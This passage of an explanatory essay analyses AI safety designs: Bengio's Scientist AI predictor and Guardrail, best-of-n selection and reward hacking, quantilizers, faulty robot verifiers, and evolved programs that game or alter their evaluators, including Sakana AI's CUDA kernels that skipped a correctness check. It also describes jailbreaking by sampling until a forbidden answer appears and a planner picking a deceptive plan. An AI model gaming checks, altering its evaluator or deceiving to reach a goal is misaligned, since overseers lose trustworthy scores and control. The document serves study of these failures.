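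Up and down are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75 per cent at 3 must forecast 25 per cent at −3. Pushing the number towards 5 would require a forecast of 75 per cent at both places, so this predictor cannot do it. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor along the way, because half-trained predictors will almost always make lopsided errors.

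### Who picks the number that people see

A predictor trained like this still has to estimate the effects of its own answers. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest asking it how probable an event would be if it output q, for many values of q, regardless of the answer it would actually give. They regard evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem.

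The wording matters because the predictor must treat the release of q as an intervention. Suppose startups with good products have tended to receive high forecasts. If the predictor treated its own answer as evidence, a hypothetical announcement of 0.9 would raise its estimate of the product's quality. Under an intervention, the announcement can change its forecast of how investors will behave but not its estimate of the product, just as forcing a grill's flame to low doesn't turn the knob.

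With this treatment, every hypothetical question has a definite answer, and the predictor never has to find a self-consistent one. The choice arises only when the system has to release something. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, looks for a q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor, y is the statement in question, x is the context, and "do" marks an intervention. For the founder, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation. If nothing satisfied it, the Scaffold could release the number that came closest.

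The Scaffold must break ties by explicit criteria that people can audit. These may include how well the predictor's probabilities match the fixed data. They may also include predicted harm, so that the Scaffold favors whichever candidate makes a designated harmful event less likely. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that "commits the least about the future". They do not define commitment in their short remark, but if it means certainty, the rule would pick 0.8 for the founder, the one figure that works only precariously.

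| Design | What the founder hears | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.4 | Her chance if nobody reads the answer |
| Oracle free to choose a self-consistent number | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | Whatever the oracle happens to favour |
| Heitzig's smallest range, under his assumptions about reactions | 0.10 to 0.40 | The baseline and a fixed rule |
| Heitzig's variant that treats all outcomes alike | 0.10 to 0.90 | A fixed rule, and then the founder |
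| Scaffold that prefers less harm, if failure counts as harm | 0.9 | The designers' definition of harm |

The Scaffold in the last row steers, because it picks 0.9 for the effect that announcing 0.9 would have. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but they want any steering to happen in readable code, under written criteria, rather than inside a trained network. Heitzig prefers that nobody steers at the moment of answering, although somebody still has to choose between his two rules beforehand, which he calls a real modelling decision.

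He offers his construction to the Scientist AI project as a tie-breaking rule, since it leaves the Scaffold no discretion. It does not fit neatly, because the Scaffold releases one number and his rule produces a set. A set may be more useful than a single number inside the system's safety check. If the probability of harm is between 1 and 20 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent, a single estimate of 3 per cent would let the answer through, but a check on the top of the range would stop it.

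The safety check, called the Guardrail, uses the predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing the first estimate would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

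### How rare dangerous predictors have to be

The Guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated the relevant harms could disable it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the Guardrail would still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Their theorem limits the chance that training is producing such a predictor at any step t:

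Pr(dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting predictors into bands with about the same training error. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would allow any probability.

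The proof is short. Training always leaves the predictor in some band, and the dangerous fraction in that band cannot exceed the product, so the overall chance cannot exceed it either. The result is reassuring only if both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, with the Guardrail wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

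Errors are very unlikely to be independent in a trained network, however. A network that underestimates the danger of gradual influence in one conversation will probably do so in similar conversations, because it uses the same weights for all of them. If a single mistaken generalisation caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be nearer to one in 100 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues concede a version of this point in an appendix, noting that dangerous predictors can be much less rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which a predictor can vary a lot with little change in its training error. They propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

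The argument relies partly on starting from random networks, even though starting from a ready-made language model would be cheaper. A network with no coherent goals is unlikely to produce a long, coordinated deception by chance, whereas a language model trained to imitate people may already have picked up some of their aims.

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argued that predictors normally learn by fitting past observations, so nothing pushes them to change the world to suit their predictions. The reply was that the model that best fits the past may itself be a consequentialist, meaning it chooses its outputs by their results, because such a model is more general than a collection of rules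 of thumb. If so, training for accuracy alone could make C_bad large.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous predictor would have to deviate from the posterior on many questions about harm, and that training includes such questions and penalises the deviations. A long deception would therefore be penalised heavily. This argument is less reassuring about a model that has learned the posterior well on the training questions and deviates only on the rare questions that matter, since those deviations may add very little to its average error.

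Even a perfect predictor would need a further assumption. The Guardrail judges each answer separately, and small risks can add up, just as two oracles' safe half-answers could form an unsafe whole. Suppose the chance of harm is one in 1,000 before any answers are released, and each answer released may raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.1. If the effects add, 50 releases would raise the chance to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that the ideal predictor stays within the overall limit across a deployment, and say that somebody has to check this for each case.

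Critics also doubt that such a predictor could be good enough to compete. Observational data often fit several causal explanations, and the usual way to tell them apart is to act and see what happens, which the predictor never does. But its data can include the results of experiments that people have already run, and the Scaffold may search databases or run code, as long as the results reach the predictor only as information. How far a predictor can get with other people's experiments is an empirical question, since the theory's accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

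The safety bound does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people misusing accurate answers, deployments in which several predictors interact, or agents that use the predictor as a component. The last exclusion is a large one because a simple program can turn the predictor into a planner. The program could generate a thousand statements of the form "this plan would cure the disease", get the predictor's probability for each, and carry out the plan with the highest. The predictor could answer every question honestly and still assign the highest probability to a plan that involves deceiving everyone who might obstruct it. Only the Guardrail could then block the plan, and only if its designers had specified the harm in advance.

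## Best-of-n: what choosing among a model's samples can and cannot do

Best-of-n sampling is a common technique in which a system draws n outputs from a model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. A company might draw 16 answers to a customer's question, score them with a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer) and send the customer only the highest-scoring one. A program that scores a thousand plans and carries out the best is an extreme use of the same technique. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, cite several studies in which best-of-n did as well as or better than reinforcement learning when both methods were allowed to shift the distribution of outputs equally far from the original model's.

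Like any other selector, best-of-n steers only if its score depends on what readers would do with the answer.

### At most n times as likely

Take any kind of output, such as emails that would trick someone into giving up a password, and let p be the chance that a single draw from the model is of that kind. The model's probabilities before any selection are its base distribution. Best-of-n can return such an email only if at least one of the n draws is one, so

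Pr(best-of-n returns one) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

Selecting among 16 samples can make any kind of output at most 16 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This bound holds for every scorer, including one designed by an adversary. Because it covers every kind of output, nobody has to anticipate the danger. With a low-bandwidth oracle, by contrast, somebody has to check every entry on the short list of permitted answers.

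A related result limits how far selection moves the distribution as a whole. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the outputs that the system returns, where q is an output's probability after selection and p its probability before. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

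which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. The formula comes from looking only at ranks. If u is the share of the base distribution that scores below the winner, then u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of the logarithm of that density is the expression above.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is not always the exact divergence, though many earlier papers had treated it as such. Their counterexample is a model with only two outputs, both equally likely. After 16 draws the better output is almost certain to win, but the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when two draws are almost never identical, as with long texts.

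### Searching for a rare exploit

An exploit is an output that the scorer rates far above its real worth. Suppose one output in 10,000 is an exploit and the scorer ranks exploits above all other outputs. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever its n samples include one.

| Draws | Divergence bound (nats) | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1% |
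| 1,000 | 5.91 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% |

For small n, doubling the number of draws doubles the chance of returning an exploit. That chance is at most np, where p is the chance that a single draw is an exploit. This limit stops being useful once n is near 1/p, so capping the number of samples mainly guards against exploits much rarer than one in n. The limit also applies to each question separately, so exploits add up across questions. A service that answers a million questions with 16 draws each would return about 1,600 exploits, compared with 100 without selection.

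Ordinary testing would probably miss this flaw. Someone who checks the scorer on 1,000 random outputs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no exploit. If the search then draws 10,000 candidates for each question, it examines ten times as many outputs per question as the whole test did.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs an example with five possible outputs that is small enough to calculate exactly. The most common output has a true value of 0 and a base probability of 50 per cent. The best has a true value of 0.9 and a probability of 16 per cent. The scorer gives its top mark to an output that is worth only 0.1 and turns up once in 200 draws, and its second-highest mark to one worth 0.4. His figures give these results:

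| Draws | Average score | Average true value | Chance of returning the overrated 0.1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

Picking the highest-scoring of eight draws more than doubles the true value compared with a single draw, but picking from a hundred leaves the user slightly worse off than taking just one. The score rises with every increase in the number of draws in the table, so somebody who watched only the score would keep adding draws.

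Wahi also tries a scorer that makes a common mistake instead of a rare one. It gives the top mark to the worthless output that makes up half the base distribution. Two draws return that output 75 per cent of the time and four return it 94 per cent of the time, so selection does harm at every n above 1.

### More draws and worse answers

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of failure. Inference is the stage when a trained model answers questions. Reward hacking occurs at this stage when pushing selection beyond some threshold lowers true quality while the score and the divergence continue to rise. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The tenant who picks the room with the highest thermometer reading makes a mild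 version of the same mistake.

They distinguish four patterns. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They count only the third pattern, rising and then falling, as hacking.

Where the peak comes depends on how much of the top of the ranking is bad. Suppose that an answer's true quality equals its percentile in the scorer's ranking, except that the top 5 per cent of answers are worthless. The winner's average quality is then

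0.95ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1).

The winner's expected value is 0.45 for one draw, peaks at 0.62 for four draws, and drops to 0.39 for 16 and almost nothing for 100. If only the top 0.1 per cent is worthless, the peak comes at 31 draws. At that point the winner is worthless only 3 per cent of the time, but the added risk from another draw outweighs the small gain from a higher percentile. In this example the best n is roughly one over the square root of the worthless fraction, well below the n at which winners are often worthless.

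In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia, a small open language model. They made the score accurate for most responses, but in the top few per cent they reversed it, so that higher scores went with lower quality. As n grew, true quality rose and then collapsed, which was inevitable given how they had built the score.

Their second experiment is more informative because the errors were not put in by hand. A reward model trained on human preferences served as the measure of true quality. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, quality rose and then fell. Where a small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's from the start, it was best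 not to select at all. "True" quality was still only a network's score, so the experiment shows how an imperfect copy of a scorer can fail, but not how often people would notice.

Their remedy is hedging, or relying less on the top score. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n candidates and picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. When λ is 0, all candidates are equally likely, and when λ is very large, the system nearly always picks the top one. The HedgeTune procedure finds the value of λ, or of n, at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower true quality. In the first experiment, where the score was misleading only in the top 5 per cent, tuned soft selection achieved about 10 per cent higher true quality than plain best-of-n when n was around 50 or more.

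HedgeTune needs a sample of answers whose true quality somebody has measured. This is practical if a slow, trusted judge is available for a one-off calibration. The method doesn't help with outputs that nobody can judge reliably, which are often the ones people most want a machine's help with.

### Which scoring errors predict the fall

With n draws, selection depends mostly on the top 1/n of the scorer's ranking. At 64 draws, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1 per cent. A scorer that is accurate on almost all samples can therefore still select bad ones if its errors are near the top of its ranking.

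*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which errors cause quality to fall. It models the score as true quality plus a random error, with an upper limit on quality. A poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same extremely high score, so what that score indicates about quality depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

| Errors in the score | What happens as n grows |
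|---|---|
| Bell curve | Quality keeps rising towards its upper limit |
| Laplace (large errors are more common than on a bell curve) | Quality levels off above the base average |
| Heavy-tailed (huge errors are rare, but not vanishingly so) | Quality eventually falls back to the base average |
| Bell curve, but widest for poor answers | Quality can end below the base average |

If the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, larger errors become improbable so quickly that only a good answer can plausibly explain an extreme score. If the errors have heavy tails, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100, so an extreme score no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The thermometers stuck at 40 degrees have a similar effect. When the scorer is most erratic about poor answers, extreme scores come mainly from poor answers.

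Gui and colleagues simulated 54 combinations of error type and accuracy with up to 512 draws. True quality fell clearly in 24 of them, all with heavy-tailed errors. In a separate test where the scorer's errors varied most on poor answers, quality fell below that of a random draw. One of the scorers that failed this way still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83 per cent of the time.

For real data they used a public collection in which 13 learned reward models had scored answers in five subjects, including mathematics and programming. Each prompt had 32 candidate answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and subject, the answers ranked in the top eighth were better than average. All six exceptions involved writing code. With one of those models, correctness peaked at two draws and had dropped by about 6 percentage points by 32. Three others lowered correctness at any n above 1,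 by 8 to 17 points.

These results suggest that severe failures are uncommon at modest numbers of draws and concentrated in particular tasks. But a sample of 32 candidates provides almost no information about the top thousandth of a ranking, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of samples tested. They also found that an ordinary measure of ranking accuracy was almost as good as their own measure of the top of the ranking at predicting where a limit on n would help, so a team that already knows its scorer ranks code badly doesn't need the new measure to know it should be careful.

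Gui and colleagues' theory also corrects an earlier result by Khalaf and colleagues, who state that for any bounded measure of quality, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove only that quality changes direction no more often as n grows than it does along the scorer's ranking. The weaker claim is correct, because quality can turn more than once. Suppose that quality is 0.1 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.9 from there to the 99th percentile, 0.2 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Average quality is then 0.83 with 10 draws, 0.26 with 300 and more than 0.99 with 50,000. Stopping at the first decline would miss the best result, and a later rise doesn't guarantee that quality won't fall again.

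### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way of selecting less aggressively. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Her quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), rather than finding the highest-scoring action.

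No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. So if c is any harm that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought to measure,

E(c under the quantilizer) ≤ E(c under the base distribution) / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that, for a given cap on how much more likely any action can become, no other way of choosing achieves a higher average score than a quantilizer.

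A quantilizer and best-of-n are close relatives. *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n a simpler method that is almost as good, and considers the proof more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which is now a standard part of training language models. The difference between them shows up in the numbers:

| | Best of 10 | Best of 19 | Random pick from the top 10% |
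|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average percentile | 91 | 95 | 95 |
| Largest increase in any output's probability | 10 times | 19 times | 10 times |
| Divergence (nats) | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Chance of a winner from the top 1% | 10% | 17% | 10% |

Best-of-n needs 19 draws to match the quantilizer's average percentile. Its worst-case factor is then nearly twice the quantilizer's, but its divergence is smaller. Someone who worries about a rare disaster should therefore prefer the quantilizer, though best-of-n might be better for keeping outputs close to the model's usual ones.

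The guarantee holds only if benefits can't cancel harms. Suppose half the base distribution's actions do a great deal of unmeasured good and the other half do equal damage, so the average looks harmless. If the damaging half also scores higher, selecting the top half leaves only damaging actions. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the base distribution is safe because its actions do little harm, rather than because their benefits offset the harm.

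### Samples, weights and prompts

Selection is one of three ways to get higher scores out of a language model. Wahi compares it with training, which changes the model's weights, and with prompt optimisation, which revises written instructions that the model reuses. All three can exploit the same scorer. If a scorer rewards length, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordiest drafts, and a revised prompt tells the model to elaborate.

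Training and best-of-n differ in what they can reach with a given effort. Training can make common an output that the original model would have produced once in a billion draws, which choosing among 16 samples cannot do. A prompt can also do this, sometimes with a single line. People can read that line, unlike weights, but may not be able to tell from it how the model's behaviour will change. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of answers passing an AI judge's check from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system became no better at its job of identifying defects.

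The divergence bound gives selection a guarantee that a limit on prompt length does not. But Wahi shows that a smaller divergence does not always mean less exposure to a bad scorer. In his counterexample, three equally likely outputs are all worthless, and the scorer gives one of them full marks. One method can only move probability away from that output, and its divergence from the base distribution is 0.28. Another can only raise that output's probability from a third to 0.4, so the scorer can mislead it even though its divergence is just 0.013.

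Divergence is also a weak guarantee for average quality. Wahi derives a general limit on how much selection can widen the gap between average score and average quality. If both lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never change by more than 2, and his limit for best-of-16 is 1.92. The simple factor of n is much more informative if the problem is rare.

### Choosing again at every step

The factor of n applies to one choice among complete outputs. If a system instead chooses one of n actions at each of T steps, the factors can multiply, making a sequence of actions up to nᵀ times as likely. With 16 actions to choose from at each of ten steps, the limit is 16¹⁰, or about a trillion.

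Suppose a harmful plan needs one particular action at each of ten steps, and the model proposes that action 10 per cent of the time at each step. None of these actions is unusual for the model, but it would produce the whole plan only once in ten billion attempts. If the system draws 16 complete plans and picks the best, the chance rises to at most 16 in ten billion. If it instead draws 16 actions at each step, which is the same 160 actions in total, and the scorer always prefers the harmful one, the chance that the samples include the harmful action is 81 per cent at each step, and the chance of completing the plan is about 13 per cent.

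A system may select repeatedly before anything leaves the computer. In blockwise best-of-n, it writes a text in pieces and picks the best candidate for each piece before going on to the next. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence to ordinary best-of-n with about a tenth as many samples. It is both more efficient and less safe because a few samples can lead to a text the model would almost never have written otherwise. It is still selection in Demski's sense, because a person can read the finished text and throw it away.

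Selection becomes control when each chosen action takes effect before the system draws the next candidates. For example, an agent might pick the best of 16 commands, run it and look at the result before choosing again.

Quantilizers have the same weakness. An agent that picks from the top tenth of its usual actions at each of ten steps could make a sequence ten billion times as likely as it would normally be. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decision processes with many steps, under the assumption that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. But real sequences of actions often do harm because the steps depend on each other.

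### Robots that pick the best of 75 movements

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated selection on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Before each short burst of movement, the system drew up to 75 candidates from the model. A verifier, itself a physics simulator, predicted where each candidate would lead and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot followed the highest-scoring candidate for five control steps, and then the system chose again, up to 40 times in an episode.

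The tasks included handing objects to people and moving things past obstacles. The researchers ran each of the 60 cases ten times for every setting. They left the robot and its world unchanged and put errors only into the verifier. One version had object positions wrong by about 10 centimetres, another underestimated how strongly the arm responded to commands, and a third overestimated it. An episode counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

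| How the robot chose | Safe completions | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, wrong object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Best of 75, arm assumed too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm assumed too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

With 75 candidates at each of 40 steps, the theoretical factor is about 10⁷⁵, which is too large to rule anything out. Yet selection with a faulty verifier was on average slightly better than no selection. The main effect of the verifier's errors was that the robot missed the safety improvement an accurate verifier would have brought.

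Results on some groups of tasks did get worse as the number of candidates rose. In the hardest tasks near people, with the arm assumed to be stronger than it was, safe completions fell from 82 to 70 per cent as candidates increased from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they picked out these groups after seeing the results. With more repetitions, the drop in the tasks near people persisted, from 77 to 64 per cent, while a similar drop in the easiest obstacle tasks became weaker. The predicted score also fell in both groups, so neither clearly shows the score rising while quality falls. The clearest example was a frying-pan placement task, where the predicted score rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while the true score of the same actions fell from just above zero to just below it.

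The most worrying result is that choosing from more candidates led to more unsafe movements that the verifier had predicted to be safe. The researchers replayed saved decisions with wrong object positions, using a rule that discarded every candidate with a predicted violation. The number of unsafe movements selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may be because, with 5 candidates, the rule discarded every option at 268 decisions, which therefore could not add to the count, whereas with 75 candidates at least one option always remained. But that is also a danger, since a wide search will nearly always include a movement that looks safe to a verifier with inaccurate perception. No filter that uses only the verifier's own predictions can catch these errors.

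Hedging with soft selection helped somewhat. When the arm was assumed to be weaker than it was, safe completions rose from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and violations fell from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. Gains were similar when the arm was assumed to be too strong and much smaller when object positions were wrong, and no single setting was best throughout. Refitting the balance between safety and progress for each type of error improved results on the hardest tasks near people, but when the arm was assumed to be too weak, it lowered safe completions on the other tasks from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent. With wrong object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero.

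These experiments all took place in simulation, with one robot model and errors the researchers chose. They are good evidence that a faulty verifier can cancel the benefits of a wide search, but much weaker evidence about how often selection makes real robots more dangerous.

### What the base distribution already contains

Best-of-n can make a harmful output at most n times as likely, so the risk after selection also depends on how often the model produces harmful outputs to begin with. If one output in a billion is harmful, best-of-16 returns a harmful one at most 16 times in a billion. If one in 100 is harmful, the limit is about 15 per cent, and if half are, selection may return a harmful one almost every time.

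Nobody has a list of all the possible open-ended outputs, so evaluators have to estimate the base rate of harmful ones by sampling. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one output in a million is harmful, they would need to inspect about three million outputs and find no harmful ones. Each inspection also has to be reliable, which may be feasible for offensive language but is hard for a long program or a plan whose drawbacks appear only when somebody carries it out.

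A model also has no single base rate, because the rate depends on the question, and an attacker can choose the question. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective way to make a model break its rules, because the attacker can keep drawing samples until a forbidden answer turns up. If a model refuses 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one forbidden answer in 1,000 tries is 63 per cent. The base rate may also change as models become more capable.

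The goal matters as much as the attacker. Suppose that a model asked how to acquire the reservoir valley proposes the secretive plan once in 1,000 attempts, and the scorer ranks plans by their predicted chance of success. Best-of-16 will return the secretive plan 1.6 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 will return it 63 per cent of the time. Small n protects the landowners because the model imitates people who would mostly be open with them. If the company had first trained the model to propose plans that work, even a single draw might be likely to return the secretive plan.

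So the bound is most useful to someone who would already release a single sample from the model without selection. If they instead select one of 16 samples, every danger, including ones they have not thought of, becomes at most 16 times as likely. This guarantee covers only the output they release. If the candidates are programs and scoring means running them, all 16 run, and a harmful one can affect the machine or change its own score without being chosen.

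## Candidates that change the evaluator while it scores them

When a search scores programs by running them, each run can change the files, memory or processor time that the next run depends on, so the evaluator may score the last candidate by a different standard than the first. The search can then return a bad program even if its scoring rule was sound at the start.

### Why the order starts to matter

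Let s be the evaluator's state, meaning everything that a score depends on apart from the candidate itself. Scoring a candidate x in state s gives a score f(x, s) and leaves the evaluator in state g(x, s). If the evaluator starts in state s₀ and scores x₁, x₂ and so on in turn, then

score of xₖ = f(xₖ, sₖ₋₁), where sₖ = g(xₖ, sₖ₋₁).

In pure selection, g(x, s) = s for every candidate. The state stays at s₀, so each candidate has a single score, f(x, s₀), regardless of when it is scored. If even one candidate changes the state, every later score can depend on that change.

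Suppose we score three programs by how many of 100 tests they pass within a time limit. On a fresh machine, A passes 90, B passes 70 and C passes 60. C also leaves a process running that uses half the processor, so any program run later passes only half as many tests.

| Order of testing | A's score | B's score | C's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | 70 | 60 | A |
| A, C, B | 90 | 35 | 60 | A |
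| B, A, C | 90 | 70 | 60 | A |
| B, C, A | 45 | 70 | 60 | B |
| C, A, B | 45 | 35 | 60 | C |
| C, B, A | 45 | 35 | 60 | C |

Each program wins in at least one order, so whoever sets the order can decide the winner without changing any program, test or score. Sixteen candidates would have about 21 trillion possible orders, and the search uses only one.

By the criteria in *Selection vs Control*, this search is a control process. Trying C makes A and B worse options, so a bad candidate can do more than waste time. This happens even when nobody is steering the search. If the order is random, the winner depends partly on luck. Steering begins when the scores determine which candidates come next, because the search can then learn to produce candidates that leave the evaluator in a favourable state.

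How much a search rewards a program for changing the evaluator depends on which programs the change helps. C gains because it holds back its rivals. A program that raised every later score to 100 would gain nothing over the programs after it, and the search could no longer use scores to rank those programs. In a search that breeds new candidates from the winners, a program that raised only its own score and those of its descendants would do best.

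Some evaluators are designed to change as they score candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs, and the best-scoring programs become the basis for the next round. In its usual mode, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object that any earlier program has found. A program's score therefore depends on what came before, and the search often produces a chain of specialised programs, each suited to a different stage. This is harmless as long as programs pass on only objects that the evaluator has checked. If a fake object got through the check, every later program would start from it.

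The more programs a search tests, the more likely it is to damage its evaluator. Suppose one generated program in 1,000 does lasting damage. Best-of-16 has a 1.6 per cent chance of running such a program. A search that tests 10,000 programs will almost certainly run one. On average this happens after about 1,000 tests, leaving a damaged evaluator to score the remaining 9,000 or so. Searches of this size are common. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from its language model, and its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

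### Fooling a scorer and altering it

Many programs get undeserved scores without altering the evaluator, by exploiting a flaw that was there from the beginning, like the stuck thermometers in the tenant's building. Rescoring a program with a known score can help show whether another program altered the evaluator. If program A scores 90 before program C runs and 45 afterwards, C has altered the evaluator. If A still scores 90, any undeserved score C received came from a flaw in an unaltered evaluator or from a change that lasted only while C ran.

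If the evaluator returns to s₀ after every run, each candidate has one fixed score and the order in which candidates run doesn't matter, even if some of them disable the tests while they run. The search as a whole is then ordinary selection with a bad proxy.

Both kinds of failure are much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by repeated selection. Six of them show the range.

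| Candidates | Scorer | What a high-scoring candidate did | Effect on the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to a faulty sorting program | Tests that the output was in order | Always returned an empty list | None |
| Program repairs | Tests with a limit on processor use | Slept forever, which used no processor time | None |
| Controllers that brake a landing aircraft | A physics simulator | Applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | None |
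| Soft robots | A simulator that took coarser time steps for smaller bodies | Shrank to a few cells and drifted along on the simulator's errors | Coarser steps, in its own run only |
| Players of five-in-a-row | Matches against other students' programs | Played so far away that opponents ran out of memory | Opponents crashed and forfeited |
| Program repairs | Comparison with files of ideal output | Deleted the files | Perfect scores for its peers as well |

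In the clearest case of a candidate changing the evaluator's state, one program deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when the files were missing. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but when the researchers read them, they found that the programs were still plainly broken. Most of them had not deleted the files and scored perfectly only because they ran in the same place as the one that had.

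None of these candidates understood that it was being scored. Evolutionary methods copy whatever scores well, and it is often easier to get a high score by exploiting a loophole than by doing the intended task. The anecdotes don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. They report that in the program-repair cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced working repairs.

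### Program searches in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, presented a system that searched for faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Language models translated ordinary code into kernels, and an evolutionary procedure kept improving them. An evaluation program checked that each kernel's output was correct and measured its speed. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the ordinary code.

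Other people could not confirm the gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), someone outside the company examined some of the published kernels and found the fault. Sakana AI then published a correction, which is quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company wrote that the search had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that it could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI said that it had made the evaluation more robust. Its revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a new benchmark on the grounds that existing ones have exploitable loopholes.

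The phrase "memory exploit" could cover either kind of failure. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for such kernels, describes a common exploit that leaves the scorer unaltered. The kernel computes nothing, but it passes because the evaluator looks for its output in the same region of memory where the reference program left its own. State carries over from one run to the next, but the candidate did not put it there. Other kernels in the lab's list call a ready-made library routine instead of doing the work, or do the work where the timer does not measure it.

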